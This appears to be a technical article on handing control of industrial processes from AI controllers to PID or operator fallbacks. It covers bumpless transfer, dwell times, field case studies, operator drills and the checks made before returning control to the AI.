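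Abstaining can also be unsafe. By the same measure, 22.3% of the PID controllers and 11.2% of the robust MPC controllers were unsafe in these tests. The stress conditions were probably harsh for all of them, but the figures are a reason to test the fallback controller under the same conditions as the AI before relying on it.

The method makes its decision once, before operation, so it cannot detect a failure that develops later. The approval is valid only for the conditions specified in advance. When the real conditions differed from these by 10%, unsafe approvals rose to 7.2%, and at 30% they reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the rate at 30% difference to 9.2%.

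Jang and colleagues recommend abstaining or recalibrating when a controller operates outside the conditions it was approved for. A plant can apply this by measuring the noise, drift and delay in its live data and disengaging the AI when any of them exceeds the tested range. This can give an earlier warning than any test of the process itself. In the heating loop at a gain of 4, an added delay of 23 seconds is enough to sustain an oscillation, and the DCS can measure that delay from timestamps before the first disturbance starts the oscillation.

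## Transferring control to the fallback and returning it

Suppose the AI controller has held the tank's level at 54% for an hour, with the outlet valve 46% open, when a detector disengages it. A PID controller with a setpoint of 50% has been calculating in the background throughout. Its accumulated error is 240 point-minutes (4 points × 60 minutes), which adds 48 points of valve opening with the settings used earlier. The present error adds another 8 points, and the resting position is 40%, so the PID controller's first command is 96%. Although neither controller is faulty, the handover makes the valve jump open by 50 points, and the level starts to fall by 10 points a minute.

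### Starting from the last command

Bumpless transfer prevents this jump by making the fallback's first command equal to the valve's present one. *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a teaching notebook that simulates a small heater, recalculates the integral term as long as something else has control:

I = TR − u₀ − P − D

Here TR is the command the valve is receiving, u₀ is the resting position, and P and D are the proportional and derivative terms. In the tank, I = 46 − 40 − 8 − 0 = −2, so the PID controller's first command is 40 + 8 − 2 = 46%. The 4-point error then opens the valve by 0.8 points in the first minute.

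Industrial controllers have bumpless transfer built in. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a PID instruction that back-calculates the integral term in manual mode, or adjusts the bias if the controller has no integral action. Engineers still have to connect the AI's command to the tracking input, because if the PID block tracks only the operator's manual setting, its integral term will wind up while the AI is in control.

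Another form of the controller calculates only the change in output. *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* gives it as

u(k) = u(k−1) + Kp·(e(k) − e(k−1)) + Ki·e(k)·Δt

With a steady error of 4 and a one-minute step, the next command is 46 + 0 + 0.8 = 46.8%. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) describes two such controllers that share one integrator, which adds up the changes from whichever is active. Control passed between them smoothly, even during a transient. An AI controller that sends changes instead of positions could share an integrator with its fallback in the same way.

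### The rest of the handover

The complete sequence might look like this:

1. The DCS blocks new commands from the AI and holds the last one for a few seconds.
2. It checks the measurement that the fallback will use.
3. It sets the PID controller's integral term and puts the controller in automatic.
4. It moves the setpoints to their fallback values at a limited rate.
5. The operator's screen shows which controller is active, what triggered the handover and which readings are in doubt.

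This logic should run in the DCS, since the AI's own computer may be what failed.

The setpoint needs as much care as the valve during a transfer. ISA Interchange, an automation society's blog, describes two meanings of bumpless transfer. In the more common one, the setpoint is matched to the measurement at the switch, so the tank's setpoint becomes 54% and the valve stays where it is. In the other, the setpoint stays at 50% and integral action gradually removes the error. Matching the setpoint is gentler, but if the AI has let the level reach 82%, the PID controller will hold it there, 8 points below the trip.

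When the AI only chooses setpoints, the PID loops are already running, so the handover only has to return those setpoints to their earlier values. Suppose the AI has lowered the heating loop's setpoint from 80°C to 74°C. With a gain of 4, restoring it in one step opens the steam valve by 24 points at once. Raising it by 0.5°C a minute takes 12 minutes but opens the valve gradually. Setpoints that depend on each other should move together, since raising a column's steam before its feed could overheat the column.

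The AI's last command can itself be the problem. If the level is 80% and rising by 2 points a minute because the AI has closed the valve to 30%, a bumpless start keeps the valve at 30% for a moment. With the PID settings above, the valve reopens to 40% in about a minute and a half, and the level rises only about 1.4 points in that time. If the valve can move only 2 points a minute, the level rises 5 points. In an emergency, it is better to accept the bump and send the valve straight to a safe position.

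An oscillation causes a different problem because the process is not near a steady state, which is the notebook's last condition for a bumpless transfer. The valve's average over the last full cycle is a better starting value for TR than the last command, as in the earlier test in manual mode.

Some actions are also unsafe to abandon halfway. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers should define approved exit states for industrial robots, because stopping partway through a movement can create risks. A plant has the same problem if the fallback takes over while the AI is changing the product grade. The fallback then needs instructions to finish the change or reverse it.

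### When the fallback fails too

A PID controller that reads the same faulty sensor as the AI will act on the same wrong reading. A fallback that doesn't use the level reading can keep the level roughly steady for a while. In the simple tank model, the valve position that balances an inflow of F tonnes an hour is 40 + 0.5 × (F − 100), which gives 46% for an inflow of 112. This isn't exact, but an error of 1 point in the valve position moves the level by only 12 points an hour, so an operator has plenty of time to read a gauge beside the tank.

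The fallback's tuning may also be wrong for the operating conditions the AI has created. If the AI has halved the flow through the heater, the same steam heats each litre about twice as much. The PID controller's gain of 4 then acts like a gain of 8, which is the loop's stability limit. The handover would replace a working AI controller with an oscillating PID loop. Engineers can store different gains for different flows, or keep the AI within the range where they have tested the fallback, which gives up some of the AI's benefit.

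Some processes had no working automatic control before the AI. At ENEOS Materials, for example, the fallback is a person.

Some options lie between a fallback that controls the process well and a shutdown. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) reviews several. McAvoy and Ye wrote in 1994 that the basic control layer should keep a plant operable even when its composition analysers are offline. Ricker's 1996 design for the Tennessee Eastman process cuts production automatically as reactor pressure nears its trip limit. Gandhi and Mhaskar's "safe parking" (2009) moves a disturbed plant to an intermediate operating point, where it can stay without tripping until repairs are done.

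The right fallback therefore depends on what triggered the handover:

| Trigger | Suitable fallback | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| AI computer or data link fails | PID controller in the DCS, reading the instruments directly | Holding the AI's last command for long |
| One sensor is suspect | PID controller on an independent sensor, or a valve position calculated from flow | PID controller on the same sensor |
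| Readings are valid but unfamiliar | PID controller, moving slowly to a well-tested setpoint | Keeping the AI's last setpoint indefinitely |
| Plant responds differently | PID controller with its gain adjusted for the change | Old tuning, if the response has become stronger |
| AI makes the process oscillate | PID controller started from the average valve position | Starting from the last command |
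| A valve is sticking | Operator in manual, until repair | PI control, which can continue the cycle |
| Suspected tampering | Local operation with independent gauges | Any controller on the same network |
| Cooling is lost or a trip is near | Safe parking or a controlled shutdown | A slow, smooth transfer |

If two triggers occur together, the plant should use a fallback that suits both. For example, if an oscillation occurs while a sensor is suspect, the fallback cannot be a PID controller that relies on that sensor.

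### Why repeated switching can destabilise a plant

*Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) notes that switching between two controllers can destabilise a process that either would stabilise alone. Suppose controller A removes a level error in one step but disturbs the temperature by twice as much, and removes that temperature error in the next step. Controller B does the reverse, removing a temperature error at the cost of a level error twice as large. Either one clears any error within two steps. Starting from a level error of 1, with A acting first, the errors develop like this:

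| Step | Switching every step: level, temperature | Switching every two steps: level, temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| 2 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 8 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 16, 0 | 0, 0 |

Frequent switching prevents each controller from finishing its correction. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, describe the general mechanism as a failure to absorb the energy that frequent switches add. If the plant stays with each stable controller for a minimum time, called the dwell time, the added energy dies away before the next switch.

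Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007), in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, define exponential stability with a bound that also gives a simple estimate of the dwell time. Suppose that under either controller the size of the error after t minutes is at most

M·e^(−βt) × its starting size

where M is the largest temporary magnification and β is the decay rate. The error is certain to shrink between switches if the dwell time exceeds ln(M)/β. With M = 4 and β = 0.1 per minute, that is 14 minutes. This is a cautious figure, because the real error may never grow fourfold.

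Lin and Antsaklis also define an average dwell time τ, which permits an occasional quick switch. The number of switches in any period of length t may not exceed N₀ + t/τ. With N₀ = 2 and τ = 4 hours, a plant could switch at most eight times in a day. This would let an operator quickly reverse one mistaken handover while preventing the software from continually switching back and forth.

These results assume that both controllers are stable. The AI may not be, so a plant should apply the dwell time only to the fallback. If the AI also had to stay in charge for 14 minutes, the plant could be unable to disengage it while a swing was growing.

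*Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (Lu and Mo, 2022) tests this one-sided arrangement in simulation. A fallback took over for a fixed number of steps whenever the distance from the target state reached 10. Without the fallback, a badly learned controller made the deviation grow exponentially. The process oscillated around the threshold when the fallback ran for one step at a time, but settled after a single switch when it ran for 30.

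The single switch is partly due to the set-up, in which the learned controller kept updating and had time to improve while the fallback was active. An AI controller that doesn't learn would return with the same fault. Lu and Mo also prove that the average cost stays finite however bad the learned controller is, but the proof requires a linear plant, accurate measurements of its full state and a fallback that always stabilises it. They tried the method on a simplified Tennessee Eastman process. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates the minimum dwell time for plants whose behaviour is not known in advance, and bounds the error in that calculation.

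Chattering is very fast switching back and forth between controllers. Course slides from TU Delft present two remedies, hysteresis (separate thresholds for switching away and back) and dwell time (a minimum wait between switches). In the tank, the plant might disengage the AI when its CUSUM score passes 12 and consider returning control only after the score has stayed below 4 for an hour. Conventional controllers don't always need either remedy. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) finds that PID controllers that track the active output properly usually switch smoothly without a dwell time. This finding is weaker evidence for an AI controller, because its response after a switch is harder to calculate.

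### Google's cooling system

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early documented handover design, for cooling Google's data centres. A cloud-based AI reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible actions and sends its choice to the data centre. It grew out of a 2016 system that only made recommendations, which operators found too laborious to carry out by hand.

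The AI estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It checks the remaining actions against safety limits that the operators have set, and the local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. If the AI still violates a safety constraint, the system automatically makes a smooth transfer to a "neutral state". Operators can also leave AI control at any time and return to the site's existing rules.

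The second check runs at the data centre, so it will work even if the cloud software has a fault. But it compares each action with fixed limits, so it may miss an oscillation made up of permitted actions. Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state or report how often the system entered it. They say that Google restricted the AI to a narrow operating range for safety, which probably also kept the cooling system in conditions that the old rules could handle. Energy savings still grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months.

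### Disengagements in later systems

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project in which DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tested an AI on the chillers of a university and a mixed commercial building for three months each. Control returned automatically to Trane's rule-based controller if the AI violated a constraint by more than a set tolerance or produced no action. Either company could also disable the AI manually if its staff were uncomfortable with the AI's decisions. Someone at Trane then had to flip a switch before the AI could resume.

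The system sometimes disengaged the AI because several constraints conflicted and left no permitted action. In other cases the cause was faulty data, which the team discovered only after noticing that the AI had been disengaged. Luo and colleagues don't say how often each cause occurred. They also found limits so tight that the rule-based controller violated them too, so handing control to it would not have fixed the violation.

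The trial also involved routine handovers because the AI and the rules alternated daily. The team excluded two hours of data after every switch so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. Another rule allowed a chiller to start or stop at most once every two hours. If the AI runs one chiller and the fallback prefers two, a quick return to the AI could break that rule, so the chiller limit also imposes a minimum dwell time before control returns.

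*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) reports 2,000 hours of learned control in a working data centre without a constraint violation. This is encouraging, but a system that violated a constraint about once a month on average would still have roughly a 6% chance of running that long without one.

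Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe longer use at car-parts plants. Their company, Liveline Technologies, has run learned controllers there since 2023, with a PID controller always active in parallel. The PID controller takes over if the AI is unavailable or sends an out-of-range setpoint, or if an operator overrides it. It has taken over while engineers were changing models and during an early deployment when the AI's setpoints went beyond what operators were comfortable with, and production continued each time.

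At one plant, the company switched off a scoring term that penalises controllers for departing from the operators' usual settings. Over six months, operators overrode 23% of the controllers, although all had passed the accuracy tests. The figure is rough, because the sample was 15 controllers and 23% of 15 is not a whole number. The penalty may also make handovers easier, because the process is closer to familiar settings when the fallback takes over. But it measures agreement with past practice, so it can rule out a controller that runs the process better in a different way.

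### Operators as the fallback

Operators at ENEOS Materials used to adjust the valves every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 times a year. The AI now does that work, so an operator who joined after 2022 may have had little practice at it. Research on pilots and on clinicians who use decision-support software links long reliance on automation with weaker skills and judgement. In some fields, people whose tool failed did worse than those who had worked without one. There has been no sector-wide study of chemical plants with AI controllers, so it is unknown how far these findings apply to them.

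Workload matters as much as skill. One person can adjust two valves every 15 minutes. If an operator takes over 12 valves from an AI and each needs adjusting as often, they have to make an adjustment every 75 seconds while also looking for the cause of the failure.

A plant can turn "operators will take over" into a testable requirement. For example, the unit must be stable within its limits, without the AI, 30 minutes after a handover. The time limit has to come from the process. If a tank trips after 20 minutes, a crew that needs 30 cannot be the first fallback, and a PID controller or a safe parking point has to hold the process until the crew is ready.

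A hypothetical scenario shows what might go wrong when operators switch off an AI controller, and what a drill should measure. An AI has run a high-pressure distillation column for three years and also sorts its alarms. It begins to make more aggressive moves, the column oscillates, and security staff suspect tampering. The operators switch off both AI functions. The alarm list becomes much longer, newer staff don't know the normal manual settings, and neighbouring units are no longer coordinated with the column. The crew expected to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes but needs considerably longer.

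Crews can practise the handover first on a simulator and then on the plant in calm conditions, with the safety system active. The drills should include staff who have never run the unit by hand. Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing robots by withdrawing their authority at random points and comparing the result with the approved exit plan. For a process plant, random withdrawals are safer to test on a simulator. A two-hour drill on the plant each month would keep the AI off for only 0.3% of the year. Ten successful drills in a row could still occur with a failure rate as high as 26%, so plants should record how long each recovery took as well as whether it succeeded.

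### Returning control to the AI

A quiet process under the fallback is poor evidence that the AI is ready to return, since the AI isn't acting on it. Before the AI resumes, staff should meet these conditions:

- They have found the cause and corrected it, or shown that the alarm was false.
- The sensors, data links and valve responses have passed their checks.
- The detector scores have stayed below the return threshold for the full dwell time.
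- The AI version has passed a replay of the incident and a period in advisory mode.
- The fallback is ready to take over again, and a named person has approved the return.

The checks required before returning control to the AI should be proportionate to the failure. After a three-minute network fault, the data checks and an operator's approval may be enough. An unexplained oscillation or suspected tampering calls for the whole list, and suspected tampering also requires clearance from security staff. If every false alarm leads to a week of reviews, staff will be tempted to bypass the reviews.

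Replaying the incident matters because failures are rare, so a week without one in advisory mode is weak evidence that the AI has been fixed. If the AI fails twice a year on average, it has a 96% chance of getting through a given week without a failure even when nobody has fixed the cause. A replay can show whether the corrected AI still sends the command that caused the trouble, but engineers need a simulator that reproduces the fault to see how the plant would have responded to a different command.

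The controller that returns to service may also differ from the one that failed. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so an AI that an operator stopped one day could return as a new model the next. At Liveline, a retrained controller must outperform the existing one and meet fixed minimum standards before it is deployed. About 78% of retrained models pass the company's tests on past data. After a disengagement, the existing controller is a weak benchmark, so the fixed standards matter more.

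The transfer back needs to be bumpless too. If the PID controller has the valve at 46% and the AI's first command is 52%, the DCS can ramp the valve between them. Engineers should also reset any inputs that accumulate over time before the return, or the AI could be out-of-distribution at its first command. Siraskar's learned valve controller, for example, receives the accumulated error as an input. If that sum keeps growing while a PID controller holds the level one point away from the AI's target, it reaches 60 point-minutes after an hour, which may be far outside the training range.

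Advisory mode cannot reveal an oscillation, so in the last stage before full control, the AI should make small moves on one loop while the oscillation detector runs. This stage should last for at least several cycles of the slowest oscillation the AI could cause. If the AI acts every ten minutes and could cause an oscillation with a two-hour cycle, the stage would take most of a working day.
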